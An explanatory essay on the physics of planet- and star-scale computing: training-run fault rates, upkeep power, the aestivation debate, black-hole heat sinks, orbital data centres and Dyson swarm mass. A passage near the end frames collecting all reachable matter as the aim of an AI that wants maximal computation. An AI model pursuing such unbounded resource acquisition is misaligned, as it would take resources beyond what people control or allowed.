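The largest AI training runs already face frequent failures. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines this as a hardware fault that produces a wrong result without any warning. Google estimated that such an error occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini model.

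*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a more recent Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job was interrupted 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. Silent corruption and other numerical errors accounted for 37 interruptions, or 5.5%. If each Llama 3 server held eight GPUs, the earlier job had 3.8 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, so the newer one was more reliable. The newer job spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training, so failures took up at most 5% of its time.

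Silent errors are especially hard to handle because they get past the codes that protect memory. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) says that high temperatures, heavy workloads and large numbers of devices all make them more likely. Meta noticed only about one silent error for every 5 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming each GPU performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Chips running on all the sunlight reaching Earth would perform 4 × 10²⁹ operations per second, so at the same rate they would produce about 80,000 silent errors every second.

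A planet-sized computer could not stop the whole job after each failure, because failures would be too frequent. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a projection that a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail about every 14 minutes. If a computer used all the sunlight reaching Earth to run 1,000-watt chips, and they failed at the rate seen in Llama 3's training, it would have almost a million interruptions per second. It would have to repair each fault locally while the rest of the machine kept working.

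Quantum computers need far more protection against errors. They store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 and are easily disturbed. Engineers therefore plan to combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common type of encryption key, RSA-2048, would take 20 million physical qubits, about 3,000 for each logical qubit. In 2025, Gidney lowered the estimate to less than a million, roughly 700 per logical qubit.

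Correction has to continue for as long as a qubit holds data, so *The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (2026) argues that keeping a logical qubit takes continuous power rather than a fixed amount of energy. It cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND of about 6.25 watts per physical qubit, mostly based on existing refrigerators. At that rate, the 20-million-qubit machine would draw 125 megawatts and use 890 megawatt-hours to break one key. Gidney's smaller machine would draw about 6 megawatts, but it would run for up to a week instead of about eight hours, so it might use just as much energy. A planetary computer would need this extra power only for problems that require quantum computing.

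### When more matter means less computation

Ordinary hardware also needs power while it waits. Transistors leak current, memory needs refreshing, and faults need repair. Suppose each kilogram of hardware needs an upkeep power of ℓ watts, regardless of how fast it computes. If *N* is now the number of kilograms, and each performs *f* operations per second, the machine needs

*P* = *N*(*cf*² + ℓ).

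Solving for *f* and multiplying by *N* gives the total number of operations per second:

*Nf* = √(*N*(*P* − *N*ℓ)/*c*).

With no hardware, the output is zero. It is also zero when *N* = *P*/ℓ, because upkeep then uses all the power. The peak lies exactly halfway between:

*N* = *P*/2ℓ.

The machine computes fastest when half its power goes to upkeep and half to computing. Beyond that point, each added kilogram slows the whole machine, because it contributes less computing than the rest of the machine loses by giving up power to it.

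In the earlier example, reversible chips share one gigawatt, and each draws 1,000 watts at full speed. Here, each chip also needs one milliwatt for upkeep.

| Chips | Computation without upkeep | Computation with upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1 |
| 100 billion | 316 | 300 |
| 500 billion | 707 | 500 |
| 800 billion | 894 | 400 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 0 |

The maximum output, *P*/(2√(*c*ℓ)), is proportional to power, so power is the binding constraint on a reversible computer with enough matter to reach that maximum. This agrees with the area law Earley found for machines with internal faults, because the power a ball can shed grows with its surface area.

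A computer can have much less hardware than the optimal amount without losing much output. Half the optimal amount gives 87% of the maximum output, and a tenth gives 44%.

### Would Earth's whole mass be worth using?

For a computer that runs on the sunlight reaching Earth, using all of the planet's mass makes sense only if upkeep is below

1.74 × 10¹⁷ W ÷ (2 × 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg) ≈ 15 nanowatts per kilogram.

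With the Sun's full output, the limit is about 32 watts per kilogram, 2.2 billion times higher.

| Upkeep per kilogram | Most hardware worth running on the sunlight reaching Earth | Most hardware worth running on the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|
| 32 watts | one two-billionth of Earth's mass | Earth's mass |
| 1 watt | one 70-millionth of Earth's mass | 32 times Earth's mass |
| 1 microwatt | 1.5% of Earth's mass | more than all the planets contain |
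| 15 nanowatts | Earth's mass | more than all the planets contain |

A human body at rest uses about one watt per kilogram, mostly to keep its cells alive. If computer hardware needed as much power per kilogram for upkeep, Earth's sunlight could maintain only 170 kilograms of it per square metre of the planet's surface. The Sun's full output could maintain more hardware than could be built from all of Earth's matter.

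Passive storage needs much less power. A one-terabyte flash drive weighs about 10 grams, and rewriting all its data takes roughly 5,000 joules. Refreshing it once a year would use an average of 0.016 watts per kilogram. This is 1/2,000 of the limit for the Sun's full output, but a million times the limit for Earth's sunlight.

Known physics doesn't rule out hardware that needs less than 15 nanowatts per kilogram. With a barrier of 60 *kT*, correcting thermal errors in a 10⁴⁴-bit memory that used all of Earth's mass would take about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts per kilogram. Radioactive decay inside Earth releases about 3 × 10⁻¹² watts per kilogram, so a machine at the 15-nanowatt limit could use thousands of times more power for repairs than the decays release. Building processors that barely leak or wear out would be harder.

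If upkeep stayed above the limit, the computer would leave some of Earth's matter unpowered. That matter could still serve as shielding, structure or spare parts.

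## Would waiting for a colder universe buy more computation?

At the Landauer limit, a joule erases more bits in colder surroundings, and the universe is slowly cooling. The cosmic background radiation, faint microwaves left over from the Big Bang, fills space and now has a temperature of 2.7 K. The expansion of space stretches and cools this radiation. In the long run, its temperature will halve about every 12 billion years, so a computer with a fixed stock of energy might compute more by waiting.

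### The aestivation hypothesis

In 2017, Sandberg and colleagues used this idea to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. They suggested that old civilisations may have gathered resources and then gone to sleep until the universe is colder. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, because to aestivate is to sleep through a hot season.

The accelerating expansion of the universe limits how cold it can get. The acceleration creates a horizon, and nothing beyond it can ever reach us. This horizon gives off extremely faint radiation at a constant temperature. Sandberg and colleagues put that temperature at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K and expect the background radiation to cool to it in about 1.4 trillion years. The slower expansion rate that cosmologists expect in the far future would give 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ K and 1.2 trillion years, but the difference hardly matters.

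| Temperature of the background | When | Least energy per erasure | Erasures per joule, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 K | today | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J | 1 |
| 10⁻⁸ K | in about 300 billion years | 9.6 × 10⁻³² J | 270 million |
| 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | in over a trillion years | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 10³⁰ |

If waiting multiplied the number of erasures per joule by 10³⁰, converting Earth's mass to energy would power about a hundred times as many erasures as converting all the matter in the observable universe would today.

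Space may take much longer to get that cold. Ćirković and Radujkov point out in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* that other sources of radiation, such as evaporating black holes, will keep it warmer. Near the Sun, starlight already carries almost twice as much energy as the background, according to Ćirković and Bradbury in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*. They suggest that computing civilisations would move to the dim outskirts of the galaxy.

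The hypothesis also depends on what civilisations want. Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more computing, and that a civilisation safe from disaster would value the far future almost as much as the present. The sleepers wouldn't experience the wait, but they would have to agree not to wake early, and they would have to protect their resources. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that the sleepers would leave machines on guard to stop younger civilisations from wasting matter, for example by banning self-replicating probes.

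### Dyson's hibernating life

The idea of sleeping to save energy goes back to *Time Without End* (1979), in which Dyson asked whether life could last forever in an expanding universe. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* gives the condition for this: life must perform an infinite number of computations with a finite amount of energy.

Dyson assumed that a creature at half the temperature would live at half the speed and use half as much energy for each moment of experience. Its power use would then fall as the square of the temperature. But at very low temperatures, the rate at which matter can radiate heat falls as the cube of the temperature, so a cold enough creature could not radiate heat as fast as it produced it. Dyson proposed that it hibernate for longer and longer periods while continuing to radiate.

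Suppose the creature's temperature falls as the 0.4th power of the universe's age, and the fraction of time it spends awake falls in proportion to its temperature. Each tenfold increase in the universe's age then brings 58% more experience than the previous one but uses 37% less energy, so a finite amount of energy can support endless experience. Endless experience would also need endless memory, but a finite amount of matter can hold only a limited amount of digital data. *Scientific Eschatology* describes Dyson's proposal to store memories instead in the angles between objects such as stars.

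Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argued that this scheme fails. In an accelerating universe, the horizon's radiation sets a minimum temperature, so each moment of experience needs a minimum amount of energy and a finite supply must run out. The sleepers would also need an alarm clock, which would use energy and eventually break while nobody was awake to repair it. Reversible computing wouldn't help forever, because a computer with finite memory must eventually erase something. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson acknowledged in 2004 that the scheme doesn't work if the acceleration continues.

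Sandberg and colleagues accept the minimum temperature, which rules out endless computing. It also gives civilizations sleeping until the universe cools a reason to wake up, since waiting gains nothing once the background stops cooling.

### The computer's own heat

A multiplier of 10³⁰ requires the computer to be as cold as its surroundings, but its waste heat keeps it warmer. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation filling a sphere 160 million light years in radius would settle at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ K if it used a single watt. That is 10¹⁹ times warmer than the horizon's radiation. In their scenario with the longest waits, the civilisation performs 10¹¹⁵ erasures but has to pause for 100 quadrillion years after each one. In a scenario they call more realistic, it runs at 10⁻⁸ K for 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years. Matter may not last that long, as physicists know only that protons survive for at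 least about 10³⁴ years on average.

For a planet, the gain would be far smaller than a factor of 10³⁰. Suppose a computer could turn Earth's whole mass into energy, had radiators with the same area as Earth's surface, and had to finish within 10³⁴ years. It would use an average of 1.7 watts, which its radiators would give off at 0.016 K. It would perform about 175 times as many erasures as it could at 2.7 K. Radiators with 10,000 times the area would increase that number only tenfold. The background will cool to 0.016 K in about 90 billion years, so the computer would gain little by waiting much longer.

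### The reply: erasure spends negentropy

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel and the economist Robin Hanson found a more basic problem. Bennett had shown how a reversible computer can clear its memory.

They begin with a model in which the original argument works. A civilisation has a store of energy that can do work but can't absorb entropy. A raised weight is roughly like this, since lowering it supplies energy but leaves it no more disordered. If only the background can take the entropy of an erased bit, each erasure needs *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the background's temperature, so the civilisation can do more computation if it waits for the universe to cool.

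The universe contains many things besides the cosmic background that can absorb entropy. A system's negentropy is the difference between its entropy and the highest entropy it could have with the same energy. If this difference is greater than zero, the system can absorb more entropy. Each bit of negentropy can be used to erase one bit of data, whatever the temperature of the background.

Their example is a pair of objects at different temperatures. Suppose one block is at 400 K and another at 200 K, and each takes 1,000 joules to warm by one degree, about as much as a kilogram of rock. An engine runs on the heat flowing from the hot block to the cold one and powers a machine that erases bits. The cold block receives the waste heat.

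When the first joule leaves the hot block, it removes 1/400 joule per kelvin of entropy. When that joule reaches the cold block, it can bring 1/200 joule per kelvin. The difference, 0.0025 joules per kelvin, is room for the entropy of 2.6 × 10²⁰ erased bits. The process can continue until both blocks are at 300 K. By then their total entropy has risen by

1,000 × ln(300² ÷ (400 × 200)) ≈ 118 joules per kelvin,

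which pays for 1.2 × 10²⁵ erasures. The background's temperature doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation. If the blocks simply touched, they would reach the same final state without erasing anything.

The civilisation gains no extra erasures by saving its energy for later if it can store the waste heat from computing now. Suppose it uses one joule of work to erase bits at 300 K. This erases 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits and leaves a joule of heat in a large body at 300 K. Later, an ideal engine running between the warm body and a 3 K background can recover 0.99 joules of work, enough to erase another 3.45 × 10²² bits at 3 K. The total is 3.48 × 10²² bits, exactly as many as the civilisation could have erased by saving the joule.

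A computer can run early without forfeiting the gain from a colder universe, as long as it doesn't release its heat into the background too early. Hanson's post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* compares negentropy to savings with no "penalty for early withdrawal".

### When waiting does pay

Once all the matter that a civilisation can reach is at the same temperature, its only remaining negentropy comes from the difference between that matter and the background. Suppose the matter is at temperature *T*_R, the background is at *T*, and warming the matter by one degree takes *C* joules. Bennett and colleagues show that the matter can pay for

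*N* = (*C*/(*k* ln 2)) × (*T*_R/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*_R/*T*))

erasures before it cools to the background's temperature. The matter gives up *C*(*T*_R − *T*) joules. Dividing this by *T* gives the entropy that the background can absorb, which accounts for the first two terms. The logarithm is the entropy that the matter itself loses as it cools. The background has to absorb that too, which leaves less room for erased bits.

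For matter at 300 K, the second bracket is 94.4 with a 3 K background and 992 with a 0.3 K background. The table assumes *C* is 1,000 joules per kelvin, although real solids store much less heat near absolute zero.

| Strategy as the background cools from 3 K to 0.3 K | Second bracket | Erasures |
|---|---|---|
| Use the difference at 3 K, then keep pace with the cooling | 94.4 | 9.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Use it at 3 K, then again at 0.3 K | 101 | 1.06 × 10²⁸ |
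| Wait, and use it only at 0.3 K | 992 | 1.04 × 10²⁹ |

Waiting for the universe to cool yields over ten times as many erasures. Keeping pace with the cooling adds almost nothing, because an engine produces very little work when its hot and cold sides are at nearly the same temperature.

Bennett and colleagues therefore agree that waiting can allow more computation, but only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up the negentropy in it. Even then, they suggest, it could fill insulated containers with background radiation and move entropy into them. This works in principle, but radiation holds very little entropy. A container with Earth's volume, warmed to 300 K, would hold about 3 × 10³⁶ bits. A computer running at the Landauer limit on the sunlight reaching Earth would fill it in a twentieth of a second.

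The reply shows that a civilisation could be active now without losing anything later, but a colder universe would still allow more computation. In the example of the two blocks, evening out their temperatures allows 1.2 × 10²⁵ erasures. Running a heat engine between the resulting 300 K blocks and a 3 K background would allow 1,600 times as many, and a colder background would allow still more. Most of the possible computation may therefore still lie in the future, though a civilisation would have no reason to stay inactive until then.

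### Could a planet keep its heat?

Computing early has no penalty only if the civilisation keeps all its waste heat, which would be hard for a planet-sized computer. If a body with Earth's mass used all of Earth's uranium and thorium and kept the heat, it would warm by roughly 5,000 K. A machine running on nuclear fuel would have to radiate most of its heat long before it got that hot, and so give up some later computation. Fuel is also easier to save than heat, because deuterium is stable, while a warm body needs extraordinary insulation to stay warm for a trillion years. Bennett and colleagues list the limits of insulation among the problems they did not address.

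They also warn that a finite region of space contains a finite number of background photons, which could undermine both their argument and the original one. Krauss and Starkman had raised a similar problem, arguing that any object will eventually stop receiving background photons and lose thermal contact with its surroundings.

A computer that runs on sunlight would do less computation if it waited, because any sunlight it doesn't collect leaves the Solar System. The Sun will keep shining steadily for about 5 billion years, and the cosmic background will cool by only a little over a quarter in that time.

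Running slowly is a better use of time than waiting for the universe to cool. Bennett and colleagues point out that slower operations waste less energy through friction but leave more time for errors. An operation that takes time *t* produces entropy of roughly *a/t* + *bt*, where *a* describes the friction and *b* the errors. This total is smallest when *t* = √(*a/b*), so a computer short of negentropy should start early and run at that speed. Colder hardware may make fewer errors, but a civilisation can refrigerate its hardware today and, in principle, recover the negentropy used for cooling when the hardware warms up again.

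Sandberg and his co-authors do not appear to have published a rebuttal, though Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarized the argument fairly. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he still spoke of people arranging to be woken in a trillion years, "when the universe is more to my liking".

### Black holes as cold sinks

Some black holes are already far colder than the background radiation. One with the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ K, and heavier ones are colder. Dai (1997), in *the ultimate refrigerator*, proposed that advanced civilisations would put their computers near black holes, with radiators pointing at the hole and insulation on the side facing away. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has about 4 million times the Sun's mass and a temperature of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ K. In principle, a joule could already erase 10¹⁴ times as many bits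 there as at 2.7 K. Sandberg and colleagues mention that black holes can act as heat sinks, but base their calculations on the background radiation.

A black hole would absorb the computer's heat slowly. However cold the hole is, a radiator emits heat at a rate set by its own temperature, and to benefit fully from the hole it must be so cold that it emits very little. The hole is also small. One with the Sun's mass looks like a sphere only 15 kilometres across to a distant observer, and could absorb at most 340 gigawatts from radiators at 300 K. The table shows the most heat that the Milky Way's central black hole could absorb from colder radiators, if they were shielded from all other radiation.

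| Temperature of the radiators | Heat absorbed | Erasures per joule | Erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 10²³ | 7 × 10³⁷ |
| 0.01 K | 6.7 million W | 10²⁵ | 7 × 10³¹ |
| 0.0001 K | 0.067 W | 10²⁷ | 7 × 10²⁵ |

At 1 K, the machine would compute as fast as a perfect 300 K computer running on all the sunlight reaching Earth, while using 1/250 of the power. Cooling the radiators to a hundredth of their temperature would let the machine do a hundred times as much computation per joule but make it run a million times slower.

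A black hole could also turn the background radiation into a source of power. *Life under a black sun* (Opatrný, Richterek and Bakala, 2016) describes a shell that absorbs this radiation on the outside and sends waste heat to a black hole inside. The shell produces the most power when its inner surface is at three quarters of the background's temperature. Around a black hole with the Sun's mass, it would supply about 250 watts. Around the Milky Way's central black hole, it would supply 4 × 10¹⁵ watts, or about 2% of the power in the sunlight reaching Earth. *A Dyson Sphere around a black hole* (2021) counts an energy source as sufficient for a star-scale civilisation only if it exceeds the Sun's output, which is about 100 billion times what the shell around the Milky Way's black hole would supply.

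A planet orbiting very close to a rapidly spinning black hole would receive far more energy, because its motion and the hole's gravity make the background radiation much hotter. *Habitable zones around almost extremely spinning black holes (black sun revisited)* (2020) describes an orbit where the hole's shadow covers over 40% of the sky, so almost all the incoming energy can do useful work. But Opatrný and colleagues calculate that a planet on the orbit shown in the film *Interstellar* would have a surface temperature of about 890 °C.

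Other cold sinks would help less. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) mentions the neutrinos left over from the Big Bang, which should be at about 1.95 K. At that temperature, a joule could erase only 40% more bits than at 2.7 K, and a radiator would have to emit its heat as neutrinos, which hardly interact with matter.

### Why patience still favours taking matter early

Negentropy disappears whether or not anyone uses it, as stars shine into empty space and hot objects cool. If the reply is right, a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should stop these losses early by taking control of matter still out of equilibrium. Bennett and colleagues add that a cooling background is a further incentive to take over matter, even matter already at equilibrium.

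Under the aestivation hypothesis, too, civilisations expand before they sleep. *Forecast for the Next Eon* also argues for early colonisation, because the universe's accelerating expansion puts more of it out of reach the longer a civilisation waits. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sandberg says that other galaxy clusters will be out of reach in a few hundred billion years. The two sides disagree about when to compute, but neither gives an AI that wants as much computation as possible a reason not to collect matter.

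How urgently a civilisation would need to stop the losses depends on how it produces energy. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star loses only about 0.07% of its mass as radiated energy over its lifetime. A civilisation that could turn any matter into energy might therefore let the stars burn, but one that relied on nuclear fusion would be losing its fuel.

Most of the usable negentropy in the Solar System is in the Sun. Its hydrogen could release about 9 × 10⁴⁴ joules through fusion, roughly nine billion times as much as the hydrogen in Earth's oceans. Cooling an Earth's mass of rock from 300 K against a 3 K sky would provide enough negentropy for about 6 × 10⁵² bit erasures. The Sun emits enough energy in 75 minutes to power the same number of erasures at 3 K. Unless rock could be turned entirely into energy, a computer would gain far more by using Earth's rock to build solar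 collectors and processors than by using it as a store of negentropy.

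## How much matter does each watt of computing need?

A processor needs a collector to power it and a radiator to cool it, and both take matter to build. If there is unused sunlight nearby, a computer short of power or cooling is limited by matter, because more matter would provide more collectors and radiators. Its specific mass is the mass, in kilograms, of the collectors, radiators, structure and processors it needs for each kilowatt of computing power. Dividing the available matter by the specific mass gives the machine's maximum computing power, unless that would take more sunlight than is available.

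The best evidence about mass per watt comes from orbital data centres, satellites that would run AI chips on solar power. Several companies want to build them, so engineers have estimated their mass in detail.

### A one-megawatt computer in orbit

Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, works out what a station would need to deliver one megawatt to its processors. Pumps, communications and power conversion take another 0.25 megawatts, so the station uses 1.25 megawatts. Its solar panels must generate about 1.7 megawatts when new, because some power is lost on the way and the panels lose 15% of their output with age. At 300 watts per square metre, that takes 5,640 square metres of panels.

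Nearly all of the 1.25 megawatts ends up as heat. A radiator at 350 K (77 °C) emits about 650 watts per square metre but also absorbs about 150 from its surroundings, including sunlight and Earth's infrared radiation. That leaves a net 500 watts per square metre, so the station needs 2,500 square metres of radiators.

| Part | Kilograms per kilowatt of computing |
|---|---|
| Solar panels, at 100 watts per kilogram | 16.9 |
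| Radiators, at 5 kilograms per square metre | 12.5 |
| Batteries | 0 |
| Structure, propulsion, shielding, communications and housing for the processors | 5 to 30 |
| Total | 34 to 59 |

The station needs no batteries because its orbit follows the line between day and night, where the Sun almost never sets. In an orbit with 35 minutes of darkness, batteries would add 5 to 10 kilograms per kilowatt, according to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026). *The $200/kg Threshold* (Harper, 2026) gives a similar total mass of 21 to 78 kilograms per kilowatt, with 41 for a reference design.

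Turyshev uses these weights to calculate how cheap launches would have to be. On Earth, the buildings, power supply and cooling for a data centre cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, not counting the chips. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a station could match this only if building and launching it cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total. SpaceX's list price for a full Falcon 9 works out at $3,360 per kilogram for the launch alone. Turyshev concludes that orbital data centres are technically feasible but mostly not competitive with those on the ground, except for jobs such as processing satellite images.

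### Does cooling rule it out?

The physicist Douglas Natelson argues in *Data centers in space make no sense to me* (2026) that cooling is one of the biggest problems for data centers in space. A vacuum is an excellent insulator, so a computer there can lose heat only by radiation, and engineering can't raise the limit set by the Stefan-Boltzmann law. Heat pumps could shrink the radiators, but they would add weight and use power. Natelson would rather spend the money on chips that use less energy.

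This is a strong argument for efficient chips, since a chip that needs half the power needs half the panels and half the radiators. But it doesn't show that cooling in space is impractical. Longest Path Search's *Cooling in space* (2026) calculates that radiators at 330 K need only 22% of the area of the solar panels, assuming the panels supply 150 watts per square metre. Even with Turyshev's panels, which supply twice as much per square metre, the radiators need less than half the panels' area.

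*Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026), a study for the research organisation Forethought, also finds cooling "surprisingly manageable". The International Space Station's cooling system gets rid of only about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. With radiators that heavy, Turyshev's station would need 96 kilograms of radiator for each kilowatt of computing. Parrack and Moorhouse expect 170 to 360 watts per kilogram from carbon-fibre panels that have better coatings and run at 40 °C instead of −40 °C. Engineers have demonstrated each of these improvements separately but have never combined them on a large scale.

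A commenter on Forethought's post pointed out that the study had underestimated how much infrared light the radiators would absorb from Earth. The correction lowers the net heat loss at 20 °C from 633 to 522 watts per square metre. One of the study's authors replied that this would add only about 1% to the total cost.

Even the best radiators in Forethought's range would cut only about 9 kilograms per kilowatt from Turyshev's estimate of 34 to 59, because most of the weight is in the solar panels and the rest of the spacecraft.

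Natelson's other main objection, that nobody could easily service the chips, may be harder to answer. Radiation can damage chips in orbit, and a chip that fails there stays broken, leaving its share of the panels and radiators idle. Forethought assumes that 9% of the chips fail each year, so over five years the operator would need about 38% more of the other hardware. It still expects orbital data centres to compete with those on the ground within three to five years if SpaceX's Starship rocket makes launches cheap enough. Solar power in space would become cheaper than off-grid power on Earth if launches cost about $250 per kilogram, and cheaper than any current source at about $50. Forethought estimates today's launch cost at roughly $1,500 per kilogram, less than half of Turyshev's figure.

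### What companies have flown and filed

In November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Each would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX must have the first one in orbit by November 2033 and complete the constellation by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). Google's *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes solar-powered satellites that would carry AI chips and exchange data by beams of light.

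In December 2025, the start-up Starcloud trained a small language model on an Nvidia H100 chip aboard an orbiting 60-kilogram satellite, according to Introl's *Orbital Data Centers*. That chip draws at most 700 watts, so the satellite had a specific mass of at least 86 kilograms per kilowatt. A larger satellite should need less mass per kilowatt, because some parts don't grow in proportion to its power. Starcloud has applied to operate 88,000 satellites and plans to send a prototype data centre to lunar orbit in 2028 (Boyle, 2026, *Starcloud's AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*).

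Launching everything from Earth would be slow even for today's needs. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*, considers using 100-kilowatt satellites to meet five years of growth in US data centres. This would take at least 170,000 satellites. With four on each Falcon 9, that means at least 42,500 launches, or about 163 a week over five years. (Tomaswick gives 33 a week, apparently after dividing by five years twice.) Builders of anything much larger would have to get their material in space.

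### How heavy would a complete Dyson swarm be?

Matter would not limit a computer that runs only on the sunlight reaching Earth. If the computer turned a fifth of that sunlight into power for computing and needed 40 kilograms of matter per kilowatt, it would weigh 1.4 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. That is the mass of an asteroid about 11 kilometres across, or one four-billionth of Earth's mass.

A Dyson sphere made of separate collectors, called a Dyson swarm, could capture all of the Sun's light. With the same assumptions, its mass would be

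3.8 × 10²⁶ W × 1/5 × 0.04 kg/W ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ kg,

which is half the mass of Earth or nine times the mass of Mercury. Turyshev's full range of 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt gives 43 to 75% of Earth's mass.

The table shows the highest specific mass at which each source could supply a complete swarm if builders could use all its material. In practice, they would also need the right chemical elements.

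| Source of matter | Mass | Highest specific mass |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | 79 kg per kilowatt |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | 4.3 kg per kilowatt |
| The Moon | 7.3 × 10²² kg | 1 kg per kilowatt |
| Main asteroid belt | about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg | 0.03 kg per kilowatt |

At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, Earth has more than enough matter for a computer that captures all of the Sun's output, but Mercury does not. A computer built from Mercury would capture up to 11% of that output, which is 240 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

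Multiplying the weight of one satellite in this way underestimates the weight of the swarm. A single satellite can radiate towards cold space in almost every direction, but in a complete swarm, other warm satellites fill the inward half of the sky, so the heat has to escape through the outer surface. At Earth's distance from the Sun, that surface would settle at about 394 K (121 °C). Cooling it to 350 K, the temperature of Turyshev's radiators, would require a swarm 27% wider, with 60% more area for the panels to cover. This would add about 10 kilograms per kilowatt.

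Building the swarm closer to the Sun would require fewer collectors but make cooling harder. At Mercury's average distance, the outer surface would be about 630 K, too hot for ordinary silicon chips. Lightweight mirrors could also replace many of the solar cells by focusing light onto the rest, but they wouldn't reduce the amount of heat.

### How much would thinner hardware help?

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a much lighter satellite that spreads its processors across thin panels instead of packing them into a central box. Each panel measures 2.9 square metres and produces about a kilowatt. The solar cells weigh 0.52 kilograms per square metre, the processors 0.23 and the radiators 2.40. When control and communications equipment is included, the satellite provides 112.5 kilowatts per tonne, or about 9 kilograms per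 kilowatt.

A complete swarm of such satellites would weigh 6.8 × 10²³ kilograms, about twice as much as Mercury. The radiator makes up three quarters of each panel's weight, so making the radiators lighter would help most. Mercury would provide enough material if the radiators weighed about 0.8 kilograms per square metre instead of 2.4.

Making radiators thinner also makes them easier to puncture. Turyshev points out that the expected number of punctures grows with a radiator's area and time in orbit. A large radiator therefore needs separate sections and valves to contain leaks, and these parts add weight.

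The asteroid belt would provide enough matter only if hardware became far lighter. At Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre of collector could supply about 270 watts for computing. To stay within the limit of 0.03 kilograms per kilowatt, the collector, radiator and processor together could weigh no more than about 9 grams per square metre, roughly a ninth as much as printing paper. The processors might be light enough, because the bare silicon of Nvidia's B200 weighs only about 3 grams and handles a kilowatt. But nobody has designed a complete system nearly this light.

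Some sail materials are lighter still. The archived Wikipedia article *Dyson sphere* gives 3 grams per square metre for the lightest carbon-fibre sail. The pressure of sunlight on a perfectly reflective sail of 0.78 grams per square metre would balance the Sun's gravity, so the sail could hover without orbiting. A complete bubble of such sails at Earth's distance would weigh 2.2 × 10²⁰ kilograms, or about 9% of the asteroid belt. It would only reflect light, because adding solar cells or processors would make the sails too heavy to hover.

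### The photovoltaic Dyson sphere

Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studied a partial sphere of silicon solar panels at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40% of Mercury's mass, and generate 1.56 × 10²⁵ watts, or 4% of the Sun's output. That is 8.3 kilograms of silicon per kilowatt, before adding processors or structure.

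The panels would cover 22% of the sphere, according to pv magazine. The silicon would then be about 0.2 millimetres thick, similar to an ordinary solar cell, and the panels would turn about 18% of the sunlight that hit them into electricity. Their mass per watt is high because sunlight is only 22% as strong at the sphere's distance from the Sun as it is at Earth.

Peters placed the panels beyond Earth's orbit so that life on Earth could survive. The same amount of silicon could completely surround the Sun at Earth's distance and capture more than four times as much light. But a complete sphere inside Earth's orbit would leave the planet in darkness, and one outside it would warm Earth by 140 °C with infrared light, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters' partial sphere would warm Earth by less than 3 °C.

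The distance also affects the panels' efficiency, which falls as they get hotter. Peters finds that a complete sphere at Earth's distance would be at about 400 K and could convert at most 25% of the light into electricity. A larger sphere would be cooler and more efficient but would need more material.

### Saving energy costs matter

A computer at the Landauer limit involves a similar trade-off, because colder radiators save energy but need more area. The table shows this trade-off for a complete swarm whose outer surface weighs 2.4 kilograms per square metre. The distances at 300 K and 30 K agree with those in *In Search of Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence Through Dyson Sphere-like structures* (2024).

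| Surface temperature | Distance from the Sun, compared with Earth's | Mass of outer surface | Erasures per second, compared with 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 K | 0.43 | 38% of Mercury | 0.5 |
| 300 K | 1.7 | one third of Earth | 1 |
| 150 K | 6.9 | 5 Earths | 2 |
| 30 K | 170 | 3,300 Earths | 10 |

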